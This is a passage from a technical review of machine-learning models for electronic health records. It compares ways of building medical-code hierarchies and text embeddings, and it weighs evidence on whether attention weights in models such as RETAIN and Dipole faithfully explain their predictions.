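For readmission, the transformer's AUC rose by at most 0.0115. Given 1,000 pairs of one patient who returned within 30 days and one who did not, it would assign the returning patient the higher risk in about 692 pairs instead of 681. The graph model would do so in 711 pairs instead of 699.

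Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, 200 of whom will return, and its nurses have time to phone the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If risk scores follow bell curves of equal width among the patients who will return and those who won't, an AUC of 0.6808 means about 42 of the 100 calls reach one of the 200. With an AUC of 0.6923, about 44 do. Choosing patients at random would reach 20.

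Two more useful calls per hundred are worth having if they require no extra work, and Thukral and colleagues point out that the hierarchy required only small changes to their models. But for readmission, the choice of model mattered more than the hierarchy. Without a hierarchy, the graph model scored 0.018 higher than the transformer on readmission and 0.019 lower on emergency admissions.

The 26 gains are also not independent, because the seven settings for each model and task share a single baseline. If training happened to go badly for that baseline, all seven would look like improvements. The significance test allows for chance in the selection of test patients but not in training, and the paper describes no repeated training runs. The transformer's middle level helped less than both the broader and the narrower level, which is a reason for caution. Thukral and colleagues suggest that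 the middle level serves as "connective structure" between the other two, but random variation between training runs would be a simpler explanation.

The study had no random-hierarchy control, but the middle level is a weak substitute for one. It added more embeddings to the transformer than the first letter did, yet hardly helped, so extra parameters alone don't guarantee a gain.

With all three levels, the transformer had its best AUC for readmission, but its macro F1 fell from 0.5786 to 0.5731. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of cases that set off an alarm), and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for patients who returned and those who didn't. Unlike AUC, it depends on the cutoff for raising an alarm. Macro F1 also fell significantly in two other transformer settings for readmission and one for emergency admissions. A hospital that acts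 on alarms may therefore not benefit from a slightly higher AUC.

In the transfer test on eICU, both models had an AUC of 0.565 without a hierarchy. The best graph version reached 0.587 and the best transformer 0.571. Random guessing gives 0.5, so even the improved models would be of little use there. The test used new hospitals and also a new outcome, which changed from a return to the hospital within 30 days to a return to intensive care during the same stay.

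Thukral and colleagues argue that the graph versions with the tightest clusters of related codes also predict best, but their transfer results contradict this. The version that combined the middle and narrow levels had the tightest clusters but the lowest eICU score (0.574) of the seven versions with a hierarchy.

### Linking diagnoses, drugs and procedures

GRAM assumes that "is a kind of" is the relation that matters most. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Ontology Integration with Dual-Axis Propagation for Medical Concept Representation*, relax this assumption with LINKO, which combines separate hierarchies for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. It builds embeddings in three steps:

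1. A language model turns a short text about each code or category into a starting embedding.
2. At every level, items exchange information with others that often occur in the same visits. A category of diagnoses can thus learn from a category of drugs even if the specific codes below them rarely meet.
3. Each category takes in information from its members, and GRAM's weighted average then passes information back down to the codes.

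The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which rises when a model ranks true diagnoses ahead of false ones. On MIMIC-IV, a plain transformer scored 28.54%. Adding GRAM raised the score to 29.96%, and adding LINKO instead raised it to 32.38%. Without the links between items that occur together, LINKO scored 30.10%, barely above GRAM, although it still had the text embeddings and the upward step. Removing only the text embeddings lowered LINKO's score less, to 30.86%.

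Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also reported results by how common the target diagnoses were. On MIMIC-IV, LINKO improved on the plain transformer by 4.0 percentage points for both the rarest and the most common codes. On MIMIC-III, the gains were 3.6 points for the rarest codes and 7.4 for the most common. The researchers concluded that LINKO helps rare codes especially, but this is true only of relative gains. Those were larger for the rarest codes because they started from much lower scores.

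### Curved space

Curved-space embeddings keep all of GRAM's assumptions. They are meant to represent the tree more accurately, not to change it, so they don't correct codes that are badly placed in it.

The difficulty they address is that trees outgrow flat space. If every category has ten members, there are 1,000 codes three levels down, but tripling a circle's radius only triples its circumference. In hyperbolic space, the available room grows exponentially with distance from the center. One version places all points inside a ball of radius 1 and defines the distance $d$ between two of them by

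$$\cosh d = 1 + \frac{2D^2}{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, $D$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points, and $r$ and $s$ are their ordinary distances from the center.

If two codes lie at (0.99, 0) and (0, 0.99) and their shared ancestor is at the center, each code is 5.29 from the ancestor by this formula, so the route through the ancestor is 10.59 long. The direct distance is 9.89, or 93% of that, compared with 71% in flat space. Distances near the edge therefore behave much as they do in a tree, where the only path between two codes goes through a common ancestor.

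In *HiRef*, Chok, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this geometry to recommend drugs. Their model combines each code with its ancestors in curved space, converts the result to an ordinary vector and mixes it with a second embedding learned from codes that occur together. They scored the model by dividing the number of drugs both recommended and prescribed by the number either recommended or prescribed. On MIMIC-IV, the full model scored 0.499, compared with 0.479 without the hierarchy and 0.468 without the co-occurrence embedding. They did not test the same hierarchy in flat space, so these results don't show whether the curvature helped.

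*HypEHR* (Liu, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared curved and flat space for a model that answers questions about patients' records. On one set of questions, accuracy was 89.5% in curved space and 80.3% in flat space. Without the training term that enforces the ICD hierarchy, the curved model scored 82.7%. The difference between curved and flat space is large, but looking up facts in a record is a different task from predicting a disease.

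Other evidence concerns only how well the embeddings fit the tree. *Hyperbolic Graph Representation Learning for Differential Diagnosis on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that a curved model recovered missing parent-child links with an AUC above 0.90, while flat models reached at most 0.80. But a good fit to the tree may not be enough. In *Risk Horizons* (2026), curved embeddings trained only on hierarchy links bunched up near the center on eICU data, and adding co-occurrence links spread them out.

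### Boxes instead of points

Each code has one place in the ICD hierarchy, but box embeddings let a disease overlap with several others by representing it as a region instead of a point. Each box has a center and an offset, which is how far the box extends from the center in each dimension. *BoxLM* (Tan, Lv and colleagues, 2025) takes the centers from a language model's embeddings of disease names and computes the offsets from the hierarchy. Visits and patients also get boxes, and a category scores higher the more its box overlaps with the patient's.

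Suppose a patient's box is centered at (2, 2) with an offset of 1 in both dimensions, so it runs from 1 to 3 in each. A category box centered at (3, 2) with the same offset overlaps it in an area of 1 × 2 = 2. Another, centered at (4, 4) with an offset of 1.5, overlaps it in an area of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the model ranks the first category higher.

A parent's box should contain its children's boxes, but the training objective rewards only correct predictions and doesn't enforce this. The offset of a patient's box is the largest offset from any visit, so one very broad diagnosis widens the box permanently.

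Tan and colleagues concentrated on small training sets. With 5% of the training data, or roughly 190 patients for MIMIC-III, BoxLM's precision among its top ten guesses was 43.9%, compared with 38.2% for an earlier box model and 34.7% for RETAIN. Their ablation added the parts one at a time:

| Precision in the top ten, 5% of training data | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings as points | 34.4% | 19.0% |
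| Boxes for codes, using the hierarchy | 37.1% | 32.1% |
| Boxes for visits as well | 41.4% | 40.3% |
| Boxes for patients as well (full BoxLM) | 43.9% | 42.0% |
| RETAIN, for comparison | 34.7% | 33.5% |

The hierarchy seems to help a great deal on MIMIC-IV, but the starting point was very weak. Even with the hierarchy and code boxes, the model performed worse than RETAIN, which had neither. The second row also adds the boxes and the hierarchy together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

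### Categories learned from text

SHARK builds its own categories instead of assuming that ICD's are clinically sensible. Zhang and colleagues group a language model's embeddings of the diagnoses into 128 clusters. They then subtract each cluster's center from its members, cluster the remainders, and repeat until every diagnosis has four labels.

In a simplified example, each disease has one number: 2 for diabetes, 3 for diabetic kidney disease, 8 for hypertension and 9 for hypertensive kidney disease. The first round separates the diabetic pair (center 2.5) from the hypertensive pair (center 8.5). Subtracting the centers leaves remainders of −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the second round groups the two kidney diseases, which the ICD tree could not do.

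SHARK then processes visits much as RETAIN does, with two recurrent networks that run backward in time. On MIMIC-IV, its precision among the top ten predictions was 53.9%, compared with 47.0% when it used random labels and 47.9% for RETAIN. The gap between real and random labels was smaller on MIMIC-III. The comparison omits BoxLM, although three researchers worked on both SHARK and BoxLM.

To show that the labels are interpretable, Zhang and colleagues list eight of the 512 clusters. In one, all 25 codes are surgical procedures with names ending in "-tomy". In another, 105 of 106 are "unspecified" or similar codes. Both are easy to describe, but they suggest that the clusters partly follow the wording of the codes.

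Patient data can also shape the categories. *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* (2025) builds a hierarchy for the codes of two health systems from co-occurrence patterns and known relations between codes.

### Text descriptions without a hierarchy

Another option is to drop the hierarchy and represent each code by a language model's embedding of its description. A rare code then gets an informative embedding even if no patient in the training data has it.

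*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) compared text embeddings with an ordinary model with a fixed vocabulary, and with random embeddings that gave each description its own meaningless list of numbers, on 74 prediction tasks at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers also replaced the standard names of all events with the hospital's own names, and then moved the models to MIMIC. Each time, they trained only new final classifiers.

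| Mean AUC | Same hospital, same names | Same hospital, new names | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Random embeddings | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Fixed vocabulary | 0.884 | Not possible | 0.810 |
| Fixed vocabulary, trained on the new data | n/a | 0.873 | 0.848 |

Using the meaning of the descriptions improved performance by only 0.005 within one hospital and one set of names, where the model could learn nearly everything from the records of 2.1 million training patients. Meaning became important when the names changed, since the two sets had only two descriptions in common. On MIMIC, the fixed-vocabulary model had to discard 69% of events because they were absent from its training data, but it scored only 0.013 lower. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) reports a similar pattern on moving to the EHRSHOT benchmark, where a model without description embeddings lost more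 accuracy, mainly on readmission.

Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, gave a language model with 7 billion parameters the whole record as text. It predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.866 for a transformer that used codes. Its AUC fell to 0.772 when they replaced the descriptions with new code symbols. The much smaller transformer did far better with codes, so the large model was evidently bad at learning new symbols, and the drop is not a fair measure of what text adds.

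A less demanding method is to use text embeddings only as the starting values of an ordinary transformer. Gupta and colleagues found that this lowered the AUC by 0.023 and 0.014 on the two mortality tasks and raised it by 0.005 and 0.001 on the two readmission tasks.

The text can also include the hierarchy. Elhussein and colleagues added the names of parent and grandparent categories to each description, joined by "is a". In LINKO, naming the broader categories raised AUPRC by 0.35 points on MIMIC-IV and 0.03 on MIMIC-III, both within the margin of error.

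### Rare codes, transfer and interpretability

Medical knowledge could help with rare codes, new hospitals and interpretability, which are separate benefits. Papers on these methods tend to claim all three, but most studies measured only one or two.

| Method | Rare codes | New hospital or unseen codes | Evidence offered for interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 levels | Not reported | Small gain on eICU, mostly in the graph model | Similarity of related codes |
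| LINKO | Gains in all frequency bands | No second hospital | Case studies of codes |
| HiRef | No results by frequency | Best on three drug classes | Plots and selected links |
| BoxLM | Tested few patients instead | No second hospital | A patient example and a consistency score |
| SHARK | Not reported | No second hospital | Eight selected clusters |
| PORTER | Not reported | Clear gain with new names, small gain on MIMIC | None for individual predictions |

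Chok and colleagues tested HiRef on unseen codes by removing the codes most closely associated with a drug class from the training data, then checking whether the model could still recommend that class. For bronchodilators, HiRef's F1 was 0.977, compared with 0.809 for the next best model. They credit the hierarchy, but they did not run this test on the version of HiRef without one, so the advantage could come from another part of the model.

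The evidence for interpretability is the weakest of the three. Similar embeddings, tidy clusters and sensible examples are evidence of how a model represents diseases, not of why it gave a particular patient a high risk.

### Which option fits which data

For a dataset with a few thousand patients and one coding system, simple grouping is the first thing to try, followed by a hierarchy combined with co-occurrence counts. The ablations of LINKO and HiRef and the results of GRAM+ suggest that a hierarchy works best alongside information about which codes occur together. BoxLM's results are promising for datasets of a few hundred patients, but so far they come from one research group.

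If a dataset has hundreds of thousands of patients and mostly common codes, there is little reason to use a hierarchy for accuracy alone. Adding ICD levels to an existing transformer takes little enough work that it is still worth testing, with several training runs and a shuffled version of the levels for comparison. If rare codes matter and the data include drugs and procedures, LINKO has the most direct evidence, though none of it comes from a second hospital.

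Text embeddings are the best choice when the codes will change, for example when a model moves to a hospital with its own local names. They should also help with records that contain both ICD-9 and ICD-10, because 401.9 and I10 have similar descriptions, but PORTER's experiments did not test this.

A developer who wants RETAIN's scores for how much each code contributed to a prediction can use code embeddings from either GRAM or LINKO. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues found that LINKO improved RETAIN's predictions. A language model that receives the whole record as text doesn't provide such scores, so explaining its predictions would require an attribution method that works on pieces of words.

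## Testing whether attention weights match what the model used

A better hierarchy can improve a model's predictions without making its explanations more faithful, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. These tests don't require clinicians, because they only check what the model used. A developer can run four tests: delete the codes that the explanation ranks highest, keep only those codes, retrain the model from different random starting values, and train it on synthetic records with known causes.

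### Deleting the top codes and keeping only them

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that classify text, introduced the usual measures for the first two tests. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model predicts from record $x$, and let $R$ be the codes at the top of the explanation:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

Here $x \setminus R$ is the record without the top codes, and $p(R)$ is the prediction from those codes alone. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the top codes should change the prediction a lot. Despite the name, it should have low sufficiency, because those codes alone should give nearly the same prediction as the full record.

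Suppose a model predicts a heart failure risk of 0.60 for a patient with twelve codes, and the explanation ranks dysrhythmia and valve disease highest. Without these two codes, the model predicts 0.25. With only these two, it predicts 0.55. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, so the prediction depended heavily on the two codes, and the other ten added little.

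Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree without either being wrong. If a patient's record lists valve disease at three visits, deleting one of the three codes may barely change the prediction, even if the model relies on valve disease. Comprehensiveness is then close to zero, although the deleted code alone might be enough for a high prediction. The reverse happens when a model predicts high risk only when a patient has both diabetes and kidney disease. Deleting diabetes lowers the prediction a lot, but diabetes alone isn't enough for a high one.

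A few details affect the result:

- **The outcome has to stay the same.** *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this explicit in its definition of comprehensiveness. If the top guess changes from heart failure to diabetes after the deletion, the developer still compares the two probabilities of heart failure.
- **The number of codes to delete is arbitrary.** *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls the choice "tricky". ERASER's solution is to average over several cutoffs. If the drop is 0.20 for the top code, 0.35 for the top two and 0.41 for the top four, the average is 0.32.
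- **A low prediction can't fall far.** The drop from 0.60 to 0.25 divides the odds by 4.5. The same change in odds lowers a risk of 0.03 to 0.007, a comprehensiveness of only 0.023. For rare diseases it makes sense to report the change in log-odds as well.

The test also needs a control, because deleting any codes may lower the prediction. If deleting two random codes lowers the example patient's predicted risk by 0.08 on average, only 0.27 of the 0.35 drop is due to the ranking. *GARLIC*, which describes an intensive care model with built-in attention explanations, reports that the model's performance fell steadily as researchers removed the inputs it ranked as important. A steady fall is weak evidence on its own, since removing random inputs would usually cause one too.

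*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) drew its random control only from features that the model could have cited. The model cited tens of features per patient, so deleting them all would have removed most of the record and measured little. The researchers therefore deleted one cited feature at a time, and separately reported the effect of deleting more and more of them. Deleting everything at once would also be a problem for RETAIN, because it gives every code in the record a contribution.

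For RETAIN, the developer should rank the codes by contribution and then rerun the whole network without the top ones. Deleting codes with the attention weights fixed would only reproduce the contributions, since a code's contribution is defined as its effect on the model's score with those weights fixed.

### Retraining and synthetic records

In the retraining test, the developer trains the model perhaps ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and compares the explanations for the same patients. Suppose all ten models predict a risk near 0.60 for one patient, but six rank valve disease first and four rank a skin disorder first. The explanation a doctor sees would then depend on which model the hospital installed.

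Such disagreement doesn't prove that any of the explanations is unfaithful, because the ten models may use different codes to reach the same prediction. The developer can check this by running the deletion tests on each model. If deleting valve disease has the same large effect in all ten, then they all rely on it, and the explanations that give it little weight are wrong.

Synthetic records allow a more direct check. The developer makes up a rule, such as a risk of 80% for patients with both dysrhythmia and valve disease and 10% for everyone else. They then generate thousands of records that follow the rule, with irrelevant codes mixed in, and train the model on them. The score is the share of the true causes that the explanation ranks at the top. This is fair only if the model has learned the rule, because an accurate explanation of a model that didn't learn to use valve disease should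 leave it out.

### The 2019 dispute

In 2019, researchers working on text began to test the claim, often made in passing, that attention makes a model interpretable. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, cited RETAIN among the papers that make this claim. They trained bidirectional recurrent networks with attention, similar to Dipole's, on a range of text tasks. Two tasks used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, one to identify patients with diabetes and the other to distinguish acute from chronic anemia.

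Jain and Wallace first ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others, one by gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a word) and one by how much deleting each word changes the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For attention and gradients, τ was between 0.38 and 0.47 on the two hospital tasks. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

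They then changed the attention weights of trained models by hand. For one negative movie review, they found weights that emphasized different words but left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. They argued that if either "waste" or "was" can have the largest weight without affecting the prediction, neither weight explains it.

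Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran deletion tests on the attention layer itself. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. For 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, one type of network kept its original decision both when they removed the item with the largest weight and when they removed a random one. They suggest that many texts contain several sentences that would each be enough to support the decision.

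Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. Ordering the removals by attention weight usually took fewer removals than random order, but ordering them by gradient often took fewer still. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient order required fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's.

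Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had reported but objected to their test with changed weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not found a model that would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

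"Attention is not not Explanation" tested what happens when equal weights replace the learned ones. The change hardly affected the sorting of news articles, a case where the paper says "attention is not explanation if you don't need it," but it lowered the F1 score for diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706. When the models were retrained with eight random seeds, the weights for movie reviews were fairly stable, while those for patients without diabetes varied a lot. This is probably because no particular words in a patient's summary rule the disease out, yet the weights must still add up to one, so each run can spread them over different words.

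Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. For diabetes, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal ones, so the learned weights did contain information about which words matter. They also trained adversarial models, which imitate the original model's predictions while using different weights. The adversarial weights did worse in the simpler network on three of four datasets, a result they emphasize. But on anemia, one of the two medical datasets, the adversarial weights scored 0.932 and the original weights 0.931. Unless the two sets of weights were similar, the test gave no reason to prefer the original weights on that dataset.

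### The follow-up on clinical notes

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the experiments on outcomes closer to those RETAIN and Dipole predict. They predicted readmission, death within a year and 25 common conditions from MIMIC-III notes, and complications of hip and knee surgery from the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

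Attention clearly improved prediction, raising the AUC of a recurrent network by about 0.10. The attention weights again agreed only weakly with gradients, with an average τ between 0.24 and 0.49. In most cases, different weights gave the same prediction.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a logistic regression on word counts and used the size of each word's coefficient to set its attention weight in the already trained network. The AUC for knee surgery rose from 0.79 to 0.81, and the largest drop on any task was 0.05, so the network could evidently work with weights quite different from its own. Logistic regression alone came within 0.01 of the attention model's AUC on all five tasks, so a hospital could have gotten about the same accuracy from a model that is much easier to explain.

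Medical reviews now warn against treating attention weights as importance scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* cites Jain and Wallace for this warning and then credits attention with "genuine interpretability" because the weights in one study agreed with known effects of anesthetics on brain waves. That agreement makes the explanation plausible, but the 2019 experiments tested faithfulness, which is whether the weights match what the model used.

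### Whether the dispute applies to RETAIN

None of the 2019 experiments tested RETAIN, which avoids part of the problem by applying its weights to sums of code embeddings instead of hidden states. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) describes RETAIN as an attempt to make attention traceable to individual observations. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that such a design helps. When they replaced the recurrent part of their networks with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. RETAIN only partly resembles these networks because it still computes its weights with recurrent networks.

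RETAIN's contributions would get a perfect score on Jain and Wallace's gradient comparison. The contributions and the gradients are both computed with the attention weights fixed, so ranking codes by the size of their contributions gives the same order as ranking them by gradient. This follows from the algebra and would be true even of an untrained RETAIN, so it isn't evidence about what the model would predict without a code.

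The objection about alternative weights is harder to dismiss. The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the risk score, but other contributions can add up to the same score. Suppose the codes of three visits would add 1, 2 and 3 to the score if each visit had a weight of 1. Weights of 1/3 each add 2 to the score, but so do weights of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, which give the second visit no contribution.

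| Visit weights | Contribution of visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Both sets of weights give the same predicted risk, but the explanation points to the second visit with the first set and to the third visit with the other.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply works well here. If the model computed the first set of weights, the first row correctly describes how it reached this score, and the second row describes a calculation that never happened. The dispute over RETAIN's contributions is therefore whether another training run would produce the second row, which only retraining can answer. The original criticism applies in full to a chart of the visit weights alone.

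### Synthetic patients and Medicare claims

Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, created synthetic patients to test explanations against known causes. The patients' records drew on 45 types of event: 10 adverse events such as a heart attack, 10 "helper" events that also raise the risk, 10 "unhelper" events such as a protective drug, and 15 events with no effect. Seven combinations of events determined the risk of a bad outcome. For example, two adverse events and a helper gave a 90% risk, and two unhelpers gave a 10% risk. Each record had up to 30 events, most of them irrelevant, and the training set had 21,000 records.

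In another version, the order mattered too. The probability of a bad outcome was

$$P = \max\Big(0.1,\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum e^{-a\,d} + \sum e^{-h\,d} - \sum e^{-u\,d}\Big)\Big)$$

where the three sums run over the adverse, helper and unhelper events, $d$ is the time since each event, and $a < h < u$, so adverse events lose their effect most slowly. If $a$ were 0.1, an adverse event two steps ago would add 0.82 and one ten steps ago would add 0.37.

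They trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and explained its predictions in four ways. The first used simple dot-product attention, and the second used self-attention, the kind found in transformers. The third was SHAP, which averages how much the prediction changes when an input is added to different combinations of the others. The fourth, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the prediction backward through the network and divides it among the inputs. If a patient has k true causes, the score is the share of them that appear among the k top-ranked events.

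| Share of true causes found | Order irrelevant | Order matters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.993 | 0.805 |
| LSTM, layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.993 | 0.818 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.85 | 0.526 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.178 | 0.117 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.723 |

Dot-product attention identified the causes about as poorly as random guessing, which would find 20% of them on average in a record of 15 events with three causes. The weights were nearly uniform across events, whether causes or noise.

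The attention weights didn't show how the LSTM made its predictions, even though it had learned the causes. Its AUC was 0.828. Because the outcomes are partly random, even a model that knew all the true probabilities would have an AUC of only about 0.83 if the seven combinations were equally common.

Cheong and colleagues also conclude that the LSTM gives better explanations than XGBoost, but the two scores aren't comparable. The LSTM's explanations had to identify two or three causes among the events in one record, while XGBoost's had to identify the 30 informative events among all 45, where random picks would score 0.67.

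They then applied the methods to Medicare claims from 2009 to 2012, predicting infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea. The training set had 1.4 million observations, and the LSTM's AUC was 0.923. They treated known risk factors, taken from the literature and clinicians, as the true causes. Across 800 test observations, excluding those with no known risk factor, the average overlap was 0.305 for SHAP, 0.264 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.017 for dot-product attention.

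Dot-product attention again came last by a wide margin. But on the claims data, the score measures overlap with known risk factors, which a clinician would expect to see, so it tests plausibility rather than what the model used. The model apparently used other information too. Its most important inputs included gaps between periods of care and a laboratory test for *C. difficile*, which a doctor would order only after suspecting the infection. A faithful explanation should include that test, but Cheong and colleagues' score counts it as a mistake because it wasn't on the list of risk factors.

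In the same study, XGBoost's explanations got better and then worse as it trained on the data where order matters, while its AUC kept rising. The overlap on the validation set was 0.764 after 11 rounds and 0.723 after 19, when the AUC was highest. An LSTM that was slightly too large showed a similar pattern. Cheong and colleagues recommend shrinking a model until its accuracy starts to drop, and using the smallest one that still predicts well.

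### Faithfulness scores for RETAIN and Dipole

Yu, Cai and colleagues (2025) directly measured the faithfulness of RETAIN and Dipole in *Self-Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks for Diagnosis Prediction*, which introduced their own model, SHy. SHy sorts a patient's diagnoses into up to five patterns, gives each pattern a weight, and predicts the next visit's diagnoses from the patterns.

One measure of this match is the correlation between each item's weight in the explanation and how much removing that item changes the prediction. Suppose three codes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and removing them changes the prediction by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. The correlation is only 0.14, because the code with the middle weight had the largest effect. It would be 1 if the changes were proportional to the weights.

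| Model (MIMIC-III) | What gets a weight | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | Each diagnosis | 0.187 |
| AdaCare | Each diagnosis | 0.208 |
| Timeline | Each diagnosis | 0.250 |
| Dipole | Each visit | 0.303 |
| SHy | Each pattern | 0.592 |
| SHy, trained only to predict | Each pattern | 0.080 |
| SHy, without the penalty on extreme weights | Each pattern | 0.738 |

RETAIN's low score is compatible with its exact arithmetic, because removing a diagnosis and rerunning the model changes the weights of the remaining diagnoses, and the contributions don't account for that change. RETAIN also computes each past diagnosis's contribution separately for each diagnosis it predicts, so a single weight per past diagnosis is a crude summary of its explanation. Still, a doctor who used the weights to judge how a prediction would change without a given diagnosis would often be wrong.

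Dipole's higher score may not mean much. Patients in this dataset had about 18 past diagnoses each, which is only one or two past visits at MIMIC-III's rate of around 13 codes per visit. If Yu and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each patient, it could only be 1 or −1 for a patient with two past visits, and it would be undefined for a patient with one.

The last row of the table shows that a model can score well without giving a useful explanation. When Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty that keeps the pattern weights from becoming too extreme, the model usually put everything into one pattern with a weight of 1 and left the other four empty. The prediction then changes only when the full pattern is removed, so the weights match the changes perfectly, but they don't show which diagnoses in that pattern mattered. Yu and colleagues noticed this and kept the penalty.

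The version of SHy trained only to predict was as accurate as the full model but scored 0.080, lower than RETAIN. Forcing predictions through the explanation is therefore not enough to beat RETAIN on this score. SHy's advantage came from the extra training objectives, particularly the one that keeps the patterns from overlapping.

### A thousand versions of one model

Yadav and Subbian (2025) ran an unusually large retraining test in *When Attention Fails*. They trained 1,000 variants of one LSTM with attention, each from different random starting values, to predict death and severity of illness from clinical measurements over time. For the same patient, the attention weights differed considerably between variants, and the highest weights did not consistently fall on the same measurements at the same times. They conclude that attention weights are unreliable for explaining clinical decisions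 based on such data.

This is strong evidence that the weights are unstable, and it agrees with what Wiegreffe and Pinter found for patients without diabetes. It is weaker evidence that the weights are unfaithful, because models with different starting values may rely on different measurements. A doctor has reason to worry whether or not the weights are faithful. If an equally good model would have pointed to something else, the explanation depends on the training run and may reveal little about the patient.

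Stable attention weights aren't necessarily meaningful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, trained four attention models to identify diabetes in eight years of Korean health survey data. Two of the models estimated a range of values for each attention weight, which made the weights much more consistent across repeated training. But in all four models, the weights poorly matched the strength of each variable's link to diabetes in conventional statistics. Those statistics consider one variable at a time, so the weights in a model that combines variables could reasonably differ from them.

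### Attention combined with gradients

Attention does better in these tests when a method also accounts for how the output responds to each weight, as gradient-weighted attention does. In March 2026, Fan and colleagues, who include RETAIN's senior author Jimeng Sun, published a benchmark of six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV. They trained a recurrent network called StageNet, the same network with an added attention layer, and a transformer on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Gradient-weighted attention works only on the two models with attention, so it can be tested on six of the nine combinations of model and task.

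They computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for about 1,000 samples per task and combined them as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The patient whose risk fell from 0.60 to 0.25 would score 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33. They used a random ranking as the control.

| Method | Beat the random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | n/a |
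| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Three of these methods, DeepLIFT, GIM and LIME, each did worse than a random ranking at least twice. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with a baseline, layer by layer. It did worse than random three times, each time on a model with attention. GIM adjusts the gradients to account for how attention compensates when one input changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of a record.

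Gradient-weighted attention won four of six comparisons, which is weak evidence for Fan and colleagues' claim that it is the most faithful method. A fair coin would land heads at least four times in six tosses about a third of the time, and the six comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and models. The result is better evidence that the two methods are about equally faithful. Gradient-weighted attention's 15-fold speed advantage is much clearer, and matters to anyone who wants to explain every prediction. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME.

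Gradient-weighted attention did worst on the transformer that predicted length of stay. That transformer was only 24% accurate, compared with 59% for StageNet, and Fan and colleagues blame its poor training for the result. They may be right, but a faithful explanation method should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one, so the result still counts against gradient-weighted attention.

### How the results fit together

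Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an effective basis for explanations "when leveraged properly", while Cheong and colleagues and Yadav and Subbian advise against using it. But the negative results are about the attention weights themselves, which Fan and colleagues left out of their comparison. Multiplying each weight by its gradient corrects for large weights on states that hardly affect the prediction.

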